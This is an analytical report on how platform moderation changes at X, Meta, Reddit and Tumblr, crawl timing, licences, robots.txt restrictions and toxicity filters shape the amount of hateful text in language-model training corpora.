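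Without such selection, a platform can show people less hate while storing more of it. Suppose users write 100 hateful posts, each of which would get 1,000 views if left alone. Under the old policy, moderators remove 20 before anyone sees them. Under the new one, they remove none but demote 60, cutting their views by 81 per cent, the figure X gives.

| | Remove 20 posts | Demote 60 posts |
|---|---|---|
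| Hateful posts in the store | 80 | 100 |
| Views of hateful posts | 80,000 | 51,400 |

Views fall by 36 per cent, while the stored text grows by 25 per cent. Views fall only because the platform demotes many more posts than it used to remove. Demotion cuts a post's views by 81 per cent, so the platform has to demote about 1.23 times as many posts as it used to remove to keep exposure the same. If X had demoted only the posts it would once have deleted, both readers and models would have received more hate. Stray thinks that X and its critics may both be right, because X talks about views and the critics count posts. The critics' measure is the relevant one for a developer who collects every stored post.

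### Meta's changes in January 2025

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, went further than X in one respect by rewriting its definition of hate speech. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that the new rules allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", so users may call gay people mentally ill. Meta also deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation. It still bans other slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial, according to Fortune (2025).

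Meta made three other changes at about the same time. It replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, as on X. It limited automated detection to the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and relied more on users' reports. It began recommending political posts more widely, after a period of limiting their reach. The end of fact-checking probably had little direct effect on the stored text, because fact-checked posts had generally stayed up, but the end of most automated detection probably had a much larger effect.

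The company's first figures after the change support this. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Meta nevertheless maintains that hate has not increased. Its main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. In early 2025 the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists no increase for hateful conduct in the first half of 2026.

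The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events. However, the category mostly covers pictures and videos. Meta also announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so the latest figures may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.

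Steady prevalence is weak evidence about training text. A post calling gay people mentally ill used to count as a violation and no longer does, so people could write many more such posts without raising the figure. Prevalence is also based on views, so hateful posts that few people see barely affect it.

Looser enforcement also keeps harmless text online. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent. Some of that drop comes from removing fewer posts, since a platform that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy makes half as many mistakes. Even so, every post that Meta no longer removes by mistake stays available to anyone collecting training data.

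The most detailed outside evidence is a CCDH study from June 2026. It covers nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and the six months after the change. CCDH classified the comments with two OpenAI models and reported an accuracy of about 79 per cent. Its main finding was that violent threats had quadrupled. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so threats increased much less as a share of all comments.

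| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 1,000 before | Per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

As a share of the total, threats and hateful comments still rose about 70 per cent, while bullying did not change. The new rules may not be the whole cause. Meta was showing political posts to more people, who may have been angrier than politicians' usual followers, and a new president took office in January 2025. CCDH did not compare Facebook with another platform, and its sample covers replies to politicians, which may be among the nastiest text on Facebook.

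In reply, Meta repeated that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Both findings can be true because Meta measured views across the platform under the new rules, while CCDH counted comments to 100 people. CCDH's forecast looks too high. In early 2025 it estimated that Meta's changes could add 277 million harmful posts a year, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*, but Ynetnews reports that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, equivalent to a drop of about 36 million a year.

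Tests of Meta's reporting system resemble those on X. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 Instagram posts in early 2026, and Instagram removed 8 posts and 11 accounts, according to The Forward. The test shows that much of this material stays up, but there is no equivalent test from before 2025 to show whether more of it stays up than before.

Survey evidence is harder to interpret. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) presents a survey by three campaign groups of 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people. Particle.news' *Meta Policy Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Hate Speech and User Safety Fears* reports that 92 per cent of them felt less protected from harmful content than before the change, and 66 per cent had seen hateful content. The sample does not represent Meta's users as a whole, and without an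 earlier survey it cannot show how much the content changed. But the groups also report that vulnerable users had begun to censor themselves. If the targets of abuse write less, hateful posts make up a larger share of the text even if their number stays the same.

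## How platform posts get into training corpora

When a moderator removes a post, copies that others have already made remain. The effect of a rule change therefore depends on when posts are copied and whether the holder of a copy has to update it. Posts reach developers by five main routes.

| Route | When the copying happens | What a later removal does |
|---|---|---|
| Open web crawl | On the crawler's next visit | Nothing to existing snapshots; later ones lack the post |
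| Archived dump | Anything from minutes to months after publication | Nothing, unless the archive's owner deletes the post too |
| Links that users vote for | After the votes | Nothing, if the linked page is on another site |
| Paid licence | Continuously or in batches | Under some licences, obliges the developer to stop using the post |
| The company's own store | At publication | Whatever the company decides |

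### Open web crawls

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Developers filter these snapshots into smaller corpora. According to *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), C4 comes from a single snapshot taken in April 2019, RefinedWeb from snapshots taken between 2008 and February 2023, and Dolma from snapshots taken between May 2020 and June 2023.

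These dates determine which version of a platform's rules a corpus reflects. Reddit's mass ban of forums in June 2020 came fourteen months after C4's only snapshot, so it cannot have affected C4. The ban came near the start of the period Dolma covers, so the closed forums should be missing from nearly all of Dolma's snapshots. RefinedWeb can contain at most four months of posts from after Musk bought Twitter, and Dolma at most about eight, if the crawler could read the site at all.

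Posts added to a pool of snapshots stay there. A post that was online for just one of the crawler's visits in fifteen years could be in RefinedWeb, even if moderators removed it the following week. Stricter rules can therefore keep new text out of the pool, but they don't remove text collected under looser rules.

Developers keep using old copies of pages after site owners withdraw permission to crawl them. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may copy which pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for pages in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational text from Common Crawl. Over 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. These owners had withdrawn permission without removing the text, but a removed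 post would also remain in copies made earlier.

Some removed posts also stay visible on the platform itself. The Markup (2021) found that posts Reddit's moderators had taken down, including some that broke the site-wide rules, still appeared in the moderators' comment histories. A crawler that visited those pages could have saved the posts after their removal.

### When moderation comes too late

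Suppose a user publishes a threatening post on 1 March. A crawler saves the page on 10 March, and moderators remove the post on 20 March, after other users report it. In June a developer builds a corpus from the March snapshot, and in September it trains a model on that corpus. The model still learns from the post, even though moderators removed it more than five months before training began. If they had removed it by 9 March, the snapshot would not contain it.

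A removal keeps a post out of an open crawl only if it happens before the crawler visits. A developer who receives removal notices under a licence can drop the post at any time until September. A removal in October is too late for this model, however the developer obtained the post. The licensed developer can still leave the post out of its next model, but a developer who reuses the March snapshot will train on it again.

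The speed of moderation therefore affects which posts a crawl collects. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, its software automatically removes a post when there is high confidence that it breaks the rules, and sends other suspect posts to human reviewers. Users also report posts. Posts that are ambiguous, or that nobody reports, probably stay up longest and so are most likely to be crawled.

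The table below shows how much the delay matters. It assumes a crawler that visits the page once every 30 days, at a random moment, and an archive that copies posts ten weeks after publication, roughly the lag Cima and colleagues describe for Pushshift. The crawler's chance of catching a post is then the number of days the post stays online divided by 30.

| Time until removal | Live feed or own store | Monthly crawl | Archive ten weeks behind |
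|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Copied | 0.1 per cent chance | Missed |
| 1 day | Copied | 3 per cent chance | Missed |
| 1 week | Copied | 23 per cent chance | Missed |
| 1 year | Copied | Certain | Copied |

The figures for the monthly crawl are upper limits, since Common Crawl visits only a fraction of the web each time. WordPress.com also offers a live "firehose" of about a million new posts a day. 404 Media reported that WordPress.com added AI products to the feed's listed uses in September 2023. Subscribers receive posts before moderators have had much chance to look at them.

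Users also delete many of their own posts. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that users of three large advice forums deleted roughly half of their own submissions, mostly within the first day or week. A live feed would contain all of these submissions, while a monthly crawl would contain only some. Two corpora of "Reddit posts" from the same year can therefore differ considerably before any developer applies a filter.

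Closing a whole community differs from removing a fresh post because much of the community's text may have been online for months or years. Earlier snapshots already contain whatever the crawler found there. For corpora built from those snapshots, the main effect of a ban is the loss of what members would have written afterwards.

### Archives, and links that Reddit users chose

An archived dump keeps text that is no longer on the platform. Reagle recounts in *On TheoryOfReddit* that Pushshift, the Reddit archive behind most of the research on bans, had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and that some people used it specifically to find deleted messages. Deleting a post on Reddit did not remove it from Pushshift, so users had to request that separately. This was one of the reasons given when Reddit cut off Pushshift's access.

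The clearest evidence that banned communities influenced a model's training corpus comes from links shared on Reddit. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on WebText, about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI included only pages linked in posts with a score of at least 3 from other users' votes, and excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive communities.

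WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, did not include its pages' URLs. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) therefore started with OpenWebText, an open imitation of about the same size, and matched its URLs against Pushshift's Reddit data to find where users had shared each page. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3 per cent, had been shared in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined. The researchers then searched for OpenWebText's documents in WebText. At least 2.3 million documents were in both corpora, and at least 63,000 of these had been shared in banned or quarantined communities. Members of r/The_Donald had shared at least 40,000 documents in WebText, and members of r/WhiteRights had shared 4,000.

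These are minimum counts, because the team could trace only documents that appeared in both collections. The 63,000 documents make up 2.7 per cent of that overlap. If the share was the same in the rest of WebText, the total would be about 220,000.

But the documents are pages that members linked to, often news articles, not the members' own posts. Other Reddit users may also have shared the same pages. Closing a forum leaves those pages on the web and only ends the forum's influence on which pages later collectors pick. Reddit also closed r/The_Donald too late to affect GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3's corpus then included an expanded version of WebText.

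The votes act as a weak form of moderation. Gehman and colleagues scored both collections with Perspective and found that 4.3 per cent of WebText's documents and 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText's scored at least 0.5 for toxicity. WebText had the higher share even though OpenAI had excluded communities it considered offensive. The collections cover different periods, so this does not show that the exclusions had no effect, but they were clearly no substitute for a toxicity filter.

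Crawls also pick up extremist sites directly. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis of C4 that found material tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories. The amount of such material seems to be small. Longpre and colleagues had annotators look for sites that plainly carried pornographic, illegal or hateful content. They estimated that these sites supply 0.8 per cent of C4's tokens, 0.2 per cent of RefinedWeb's and 1.8 per cent of Dolma's, but the margins of error are larger than the estimates.

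### Licences and the duty to delete

In 2024 Reddit signed licences with Google for $60 million a year and with OpenAI for $70 million, according to TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent*. Licensees must use Reddit's Compliance API, which alerts them when users delete posts, and their contracts require them to stop using the deleted text, according to the National Law Review.

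Reddit's May 2024 policy covers some moderation as well as deletion by users. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes wording that also requires partners to respect the removal of "any content we remove for violating our Content Policy". On a plain reading, this applies to posts that break Reddit's site-wide rules. It doesn't obviously apply to posts that volunteer moderators remove under a single community's rules, such as a ban on reposts. Licensees may therefore be free to keep a good deal of text that visitors can no longer see.

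Deleting a post doesn't remove it from models already trained on it. Pixel Envy argues that nobody will retrain a model each time a user deletes a post, so it is misleading to suggest that deleted posts can't end up in AI models. A developer that keeps its dataset up to date can train its next model without the deleted posts, but outsiders can't easily check that it has done so, since developers seldom publish their training data.

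X sets a stricter deadline. Under its developer rules, anyone who stores posts must delete them within 24 hours if X removes or suspends them, and must delete all X data within ten business days of losing access. An older version, *Privacy and control are essential*, sets a looser deadline of as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours of a request. The deadline hardly matters for training data, because the current rules forbid training any model except Grok on X's data.

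Academic copies fall under similar rules. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires researchers to rerun their queries on the latest export so that their findings reflect removals. This protects users but makes moderation harder to study, because researchers who comply cannot keep the removed posts needed to compare corpora from before and after a removal.

### What a platform keeps for itself

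A company that trains on its own platform doesn't need a crawler or a licence from anyone else. It has every post from the moment of publication, and it may keep posts on its servers after hiding them from the public. Users generally can't prevent this use of their posts. According to *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit's user agreement gives the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to what users post, which expressly covers training AI models.

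Tumblr shows how removed posts can slip into a company's own export. In 2024 404 Media's *Tumblr and WordPress to Sell Users’ Data to Train AI Tools* described an internal message by Cyle Gage, a product manager there. Tumblr had been preparing data for OpenAI and the image generator Midjourney, and staff had compiled all public posts from 2014 to 2023. Gage wrote that the query had also picked up posts that it should have left out:

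- posts on deleted or suspended blogs
- private posts on public blogs
- private answers, and questions that users had not yet answered
- posts that Tumblr would now mark as explicit
- material from brands' paid blogs

The suspended blogs matter most here because Tumblr had banned the accounts but still kept their text in its database, where an ordinary query could find it. The explicit posts are a further problem because Tumblr banned adult content midway through the period. A dump of the whole period can mix posts from before and after that ban unless somebody applies the new definition of adult content to the old posts.

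It is unclear whether Tumblr ever sent the faulty data. Gage may have been describing what staff still had to remove before delivery. The message is therefore evidence that data from suspended accounts can easily get into a training set, but not that any model learned from it.

xAI has been in the same position as Tumblr since it acquired X in March 2025. X's 24-hour deadline is a duty on outside developers, so it is no guide to what xAI does with posts that X has removed.

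### Are banned communities easier to crawl in their new homes?

Banning a community could make its text more available to developers. If a group banned from a platform that blocks crawlers sets up its own open forum, anyone can collect the group's posts there. Before the ban, only the platform and its licensees could use the group's text.

The possibility that a ban could make a community's writing easier to collect is fairly new. When Reddit closed r/The_Donald in 2020, Reddit's pages were still open to crawlers, so members' later writing was no easier to collect on their new site than it would have been on Reddit. Since July 2024, Reddit has told nearly all crawlers not to access its pages, so a community it bans today could well move to a site that is open to them.

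No published study appears to have tested the idea, for example by counting tokens from such forums in successive snapshots. The closest evidence comes from news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23 per cent in September 2023, while the share of misinformation sites had stayed below 10 per cent.

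Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern by political leaning. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, was blocked by 58.0 per cent of politically neutral outlets, 19.6 per cent of left-leaning ones and 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. They also compared FineWeb, a large corpus built from Common Crawl, in 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from highly factual sources fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent, while hyperpartisan content rose from 19.3 to 24.8 per cent on the right and from 18.9 to 22.4 per cent on the left. The hyperpartisan percentages must refer to a narrower body of text than the whole corpus, and blocking may not be the only reason for the changes.

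Like a misinformation site, a forum for a banned community has little prospect of selling a licence and may want as many readers as possible. It is also likely to be small, and small sites block AI crawlers less often. Among the thousand most popular websites, 25.2 per cent barred GPTBot, compared with 10.6 per cent of the top million.

Some banned communities have probably become easier to crawl, but there are reasons for doubt, and nobody knows how much text this adds. Some sites refuse crawlers' requests whatever their robots.txt file contains, and reputable and misinformation sites differ much less in this than in their robots.txt rules. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9 per cent of reputable sites and 9.8 per cent of misinformation sites refused two crawler names associated with Anthropic. A banned group may also move to private chat channels that no crawler can enter,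 or write much less after the move, as r/The_Donald's members did.

### Who can still collect posts

Access to platform text has narrowed quickly since 2023. Longpre and colleagues traced the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains back to 2016. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from domains that fully barred at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent, and 20 to 33 per cent among the largest domains. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the rise. Terms of service restricted even more, about 45 per cent of C4's tokens, although most crawlers ignore them.

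The team predicted that such limits would make training data older and shift it away from news and forums. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5 per cent of the million most visited websites barred Common Crawl by September 2025. Older snapshots remain available, so a developer that respects current restrictions may have many posts from before a recent rule change and few from after it.

A robots.txt file works only if crawlers obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, however, describe one of the two as finding only moderate compliance, partly because some bots pretend to be others. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used bots that did not identify themselves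 to fetch pages from sites that barred its crawler. A page's text may also get into a corpus through users, even if the site bars the training crawler, when somebody asks a chatbot to read the page and the developer later trains on the conversation.

Reddit's restrictions are especially tight. On 1 July 2024 it replaced its robots.txt file with one that bars every crawler from the whole site. Google receives a different file that still allows crawling, as a consultancy showed three days later by fetching the page with one of Google's testing tools. Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines could no longer index new conversations. Reddit had promised to exempt the Internet Archive but cut it off in August 2025. Rijo takes most of this account from a court filing by SerpApi, a scraping company that Reddit is suing, though Microsoft has confirmed that Bing stopped crawling Reddit on 1 July 2024.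 Since Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, its snapshots should contain very little that Reddit users have written since mid-2024.

X's terms of 4 June 2025 banned other developers from using its posts to train or fine-tune large models, according to Vidonne (2025) in *X ban using its content or API*. X had previously allowed some outside training and loosened its terms in October 2024, but it reversed course after xAI bought the company, iAfrica reports. Vidonne suggests that X wanted to keep the competitive value of its posts for its own AI, and might later sell exclusive access.

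Reddit has also gone to court to try to enforce its terms. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, alleging that the company scraped posts between December 2021 and October 2024 without a licence. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it disagreed and would defend itself. Reddit argues in its complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, that without a formal agreement it cannot make third parties respect users' deletions. It wants Anthropic to delete all datasets and models that contain Reddit content, The Decoder reports. Such an order would go further than the licences, which require a developer to stop using deleted posts but not to scrap a model already trained on them.

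No court has yet decided whether Anthropic did anything wrong. A federal judge sent Reddit's case back to a California state court in March 2026 because its five claims concern contracts, access and privacy, not copyright. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that parts of the order read like findings against Anthropic but rest on Reddit's allegations.

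In its other suit, filed in October 2025, Reddit alleges that SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies took Reddit posts indirectly, from Google's search results. On 31 July 2026 a judge in Manhattan dismissed three of the claims against SerpApi and let the rest proceed. SerpApi replied in August that Reddit's arrangement with Google breaks antitrust law. The case was still ongoing in late 2026.

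If Reddit wins, developers without a licence will have even less reason to risk scraping the site. If SerpApi's antitrust claims succeed, Reddit may have to admit more crawlers, and its current moderation would then shape the text in open corpora again. Among developers that follow X's terms, xAI is already the only one whose training text can be affected by a change in X's rules, except through quotations and copies on other sites.

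## How far a rule change can shift a corpus

A platform's posts can enter a corpus and still change it very little, because they sit among text from many other sources. Let w be the platform's share of the corpus, t the toxic share of the platform's text, and o the toxic share of everything else. The toxic share of the whole corpus is then

T = wt + (1 − w)o

If w and o stay the same, a rule change that moves t moves T by w times as much.

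Suppose a platform loosens its rules and the toxic share of its text rises from 4 to 6 per cent. This is a 50 per cent increase, similar to the rise in hateful posts after Musk bought Twitter. For simplicity, suppose also that nothing else in the corpus is toxic, so o = 0.

| Platform's share of the corpus | Toxic share before | Toxic share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.08 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 0.04 points |
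| 50 per cent | 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 point |

Toxic text grows by half in both corpora, but in the first it goes from 8 tokens in every 10,000 to 12.

In reality, o is well above zero. When Longpre and colleagues used Perspective to score a version of C4 for toxicity, 2 per cent of the data scored above 0.95 and 24 per cent scored above 0.5. In the Pile, an open corpus that combines 22 sources, books were the most toxic category. If o is 2 per cent, the first corpus in the example goes from 2.04 to 2.08 per cent toxic, so its toxic text grows by only about a fiftieth. The second goes from 3 to 4 per cent.

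Older posts dilute the effect further. If a quarter of the platform's text in the corpus dates from after the new rule, the shift is a quarter as large, 0.01 points in the first corpus and 0.25 in the second.

The platform's share may also change, for example because users leave. If Δ stands for a change and t′ for the new toxic share of the platform's text, then

ΔT = wΔt + (t′ − o)Δw

If o = 0 and w fell from 50 to 45 per cent, the rise in the second corpus would be 0.7 points instead of 1. Developers who decide in advance how much of each source to use keep w fixed.

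### How much of a corpus is social text?

Some older models were trained on a lot of conversation. Longpre and colleagues list the training data of 17 models, grouping forums, social media and other conversations as dialogue. Dialogue made up 50 per cent of the data for Google's LaMDA and PaLM, 28 per cent for Google's GLaM, and 2 per cent for Meta's first LLaMA model.

These figures combine many platforms, so a single platform could have reached 50 per cent of LaMDA's or PaLM's data only if it supplied all the dialogue. But they leave out any forum pages that developers collected in general web crawls.

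Most of the newest training mixtures that developers have disclosed have no social category. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the breakdown for the first open model from Reflection, an American AI company. The model's 23.8 trillion training tokens were 35 per cent English web text, 5 per cent web text in other languages, 35.5 per cent code and 23.9 per cent science and technical material. The rest, under 1 per cent, is labelled "other".

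For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took 76.1 per cent of the pretraining mix from general web pages and none from a separate social media source. In a later training stage of 100 billion tokens, 5.9 per cent came from "Reddit To Flashcards", a set of synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit text. Those Reddit-based tokens equal about a thousandth of the number used in pretraining, but developers choose material for this late stage because they expect it to have a large effect for its size.

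The data mix for two Korean models changed during training. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), web text made up 69.9 per cent of the first stage but only about 10 per cent of the last. Across all stages, it made up about 60 per cent of the tokens. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists a question-and-answer category for the earlier model that fell from 13 per cent in the first stage to 5.4 per cent in the third. That category could include both forum threads and questions that developers generated for training.

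Researchers sometimes use much more social text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small experimental models trained on a mix that was 11.9 per cent Reddit. The table below applies the example's two-point rise to the shares that developers or researchers have reported.

| Training data | Category | Share | Change in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA and PaLM | Dialogue and forums | 50 per cent | 1 point |
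| GLaM | Dialogue and forums | 28 per cent | 0.56 points |
| Experimental models, 2026 | Reddit | 11.9 per cent | 0.24 points |
| LLaMA | Dialogue and forums | 2 per cent | 0.04 points |

Any one platform probably supplies little of the web text in Beam and Olmo 3, though the exact share is unknown. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found pages from about 14.7 million web domains in a cleaned, 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. Reddit has also barred nearly all crawlers since 2024. If one platform supplied 1 per cent of Beam's English web text, its share of the whole mix would be 0.35 per cent, and the two-point rise would shift the corpus by 0.007 points.

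For most other models, outsiders cannot do even this rough calculation. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audits the documentation of 41 models, or groups of models, with downloadable weights. Only three met the audit's standard for detail on the makeup of their training data, and none of those three was among the 27 whose developers released little beyond the weights. Meta named its sources and their shares for the first LLaMA, but its reports on later versions give only broader categories.

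### Filters as a second round of moderation

Developers filter the text a platform has allowed before training on it. Suppose a developer's toxicity filter catches 90 per cent of toxic documents. In the corpus where the platform supplies half the text, the rule change then raises the toxic share from about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, a shift of about 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. The toxic share still grows by half, because the filter removes the same fraction of toxic documents before and after the rule change.

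Many developers have not used a toxicity filter. Of the 17 models that Longpre and colleagues list, only four were trained on data filtered for toxicity, including LaMDA but not PaLM or GLaM. For Olmo 3's web text, Ettinger and colleagues describe a blocklist of spam and adult sites and a quality classifier, but no toxicity classifier.

A filter also keeps documents that score just under its threshold. Longpre and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.7 removed 14 per cent of C4's data and a threshold of 0.5 removed 24 per cent, so a developer who chose 0.7 would keep the tenth of the data that scored between the two. If a platform's new rules mainly encouraged rude posts in that range, the corpus would get ruder but the filter would remove no more than before.

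Hostile text can get a much lower toxicity score if it is politely worded. Meta's 2025 rules let users call gay people mentally ill, which they can do without a slur or a swear word. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of the existing toxic text but only half of what a rule change adds. The corpus then shifts by about 0.5 points, five times as much as if the filter caught 90 per cent of both.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and two were classifiers. The team then ran MD-Judge, a model built to detect unsafe text, on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters. The model classed 2,948 of them, about 1 per cent, as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people.

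That figure probably overstates the number of hostile sentences. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those that MD-Judge or two similar models had flagged. The sample contained extra cases on which the models disagreed, so the rate may differ for the 2,948 sentences.

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters usually do. Reflection began with 100.8 trillion tokens of non-technical English web text. Removing duplicates left 47 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length left 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion. Reflection handled pages on mathematics, code and science separately because standard rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the technical text it wanted to keep, but it made no such exception for forum threads and comment sections on other subjects.

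Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than less toxic ones, perhaps because books often contain both careful prose and strong language. Reflection tested its quality classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects to check that it did not reject them for their subject.

The choice of quality filter can also change how much social text a corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then compared the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational text, with the filter from the DCLM project. Both increased the share of question-and-answer forums, but DCLM's kept many more comment sections. A developer who switches filters may therefore change the amount of social text even if no platform changes a rule.

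A forum's moderation may even affect which pages from other sites enter a model's training data. The examples of good text used to train Olmo 3's quality classifier included ELI5, a dataset of answers from a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The community's moderators influence which answers remain, and the classifier gives higher scores to web pages that resemble those answers. The effect is probably small, since ELI5 was one of four sets of good examples.

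### What disappears along with toxic posts

T measures only toxicity, but removing toxic posts also changes which subjects and opinions a corpus contains. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) measured this change in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*. They started with a sample of American Twitter users that other researchers had drawn by generating random account numbers. They collected about 400 million tweets from the 432,882 users whose accounts were still active in early 2022, then randomly selected 5 million political tweets from these.

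They turned each tweet into an embedding of 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings lay close together. They then deleted every tweet above a chosen Perspective score and compared the embeddings before and after, using a standard measure called the Bhattacharyya distance:

D = ⅛(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings before and after. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how widely the tweets spread and in which directions, and Σ is their average. The first term grows when the average embedding changes, and the second grows when the spread does. If neither changes, D is zero.

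With a cut-off of 0.8, the filter removed 3 per cent of the tweets, and D rose to about 0.07 on the paper's graphs (the text gives 0.7, apparently by mistake). As a control, the team deleted the same number of tweets at random, and D stayed close to zero, so the change came from which tweets the filter removed rather than how many.

Habibi and colleagues used software to sort the tweets into 67 topics, then deleted topics at random. They had to delete four topics, containing 6 per cent of the tweets, to match the distance produced by removing toxic posts. Per tweet, removing toxic posts changed the content about twice as much as removing random topics.

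Almost all of the change (96 per cent) came from the remaining tweets being more alike, while the average tweet hardly moved. Insults against politicians were the topic most affected, and the filter also removed many tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. Leaving out tweets with insults made almost no difference to the overall result. The pattern also held with other embedding models, other toxicity classifiers, and tweets in German and Italian.

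Some of this change could reflect only the loss of swearing. To test that, the team used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to reword every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5 in milder language, which lowered the average score of those tweets from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing toxic tweets with the reworded versions changed the content less than deleting them, especially at lower cut-offs. At the highest cut-offs the two methods differed little, because many of those tweets contained nothing but abuse.

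In another test, the team removed the embedding features that distinguished toxic tweets from their rewritten versions. Deleting the toxic tweets still changed the content, though somewhat less. Both tests suggest that a toxicity filter removes subjects and opinions as well as bad language.

Rewriting abusive tweets could help a developer keep their subjects without the abuse, but the paper's examples show problems. One tweet accused the Prophet Muhammad of specific crimes, and the rewrite says only that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial. Another proposed putting gay, Black and Mexican people on an island together, and the rewrite keeps the proposal but names the groups more politely. A model trained on that rewrite would still be exposed to the hostile idea, in wording that a toxicity filter is more likely to pass.

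Habibi and colleagues do not argue that every deleted tweet was worth keeping, and D does not separate the loss of a threat from the loss of an unusual opinion. Twitter had already moderated the tweets, so the results describe an extra round of filtering, which is roughly what a model developer does. The comparison with four topics applies only to political tweets. If such tweets made up 2 per cent of a corpus's text, the same deletions would change its overall content far less.

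### Whose writing the filters remove

Filters can also remove harmless writing by or about particular groups. The original version of C4 excluded any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, cites earlier evidence that this list disproportionately removed text in the dialect. It also finds that open corpora often underrepresent or misrepresent the dialect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed the filters described in 55 technical reports and tested how they affect groups vulnerable to discrimination. The filters reduced harmful content but also left these groups less well represented.

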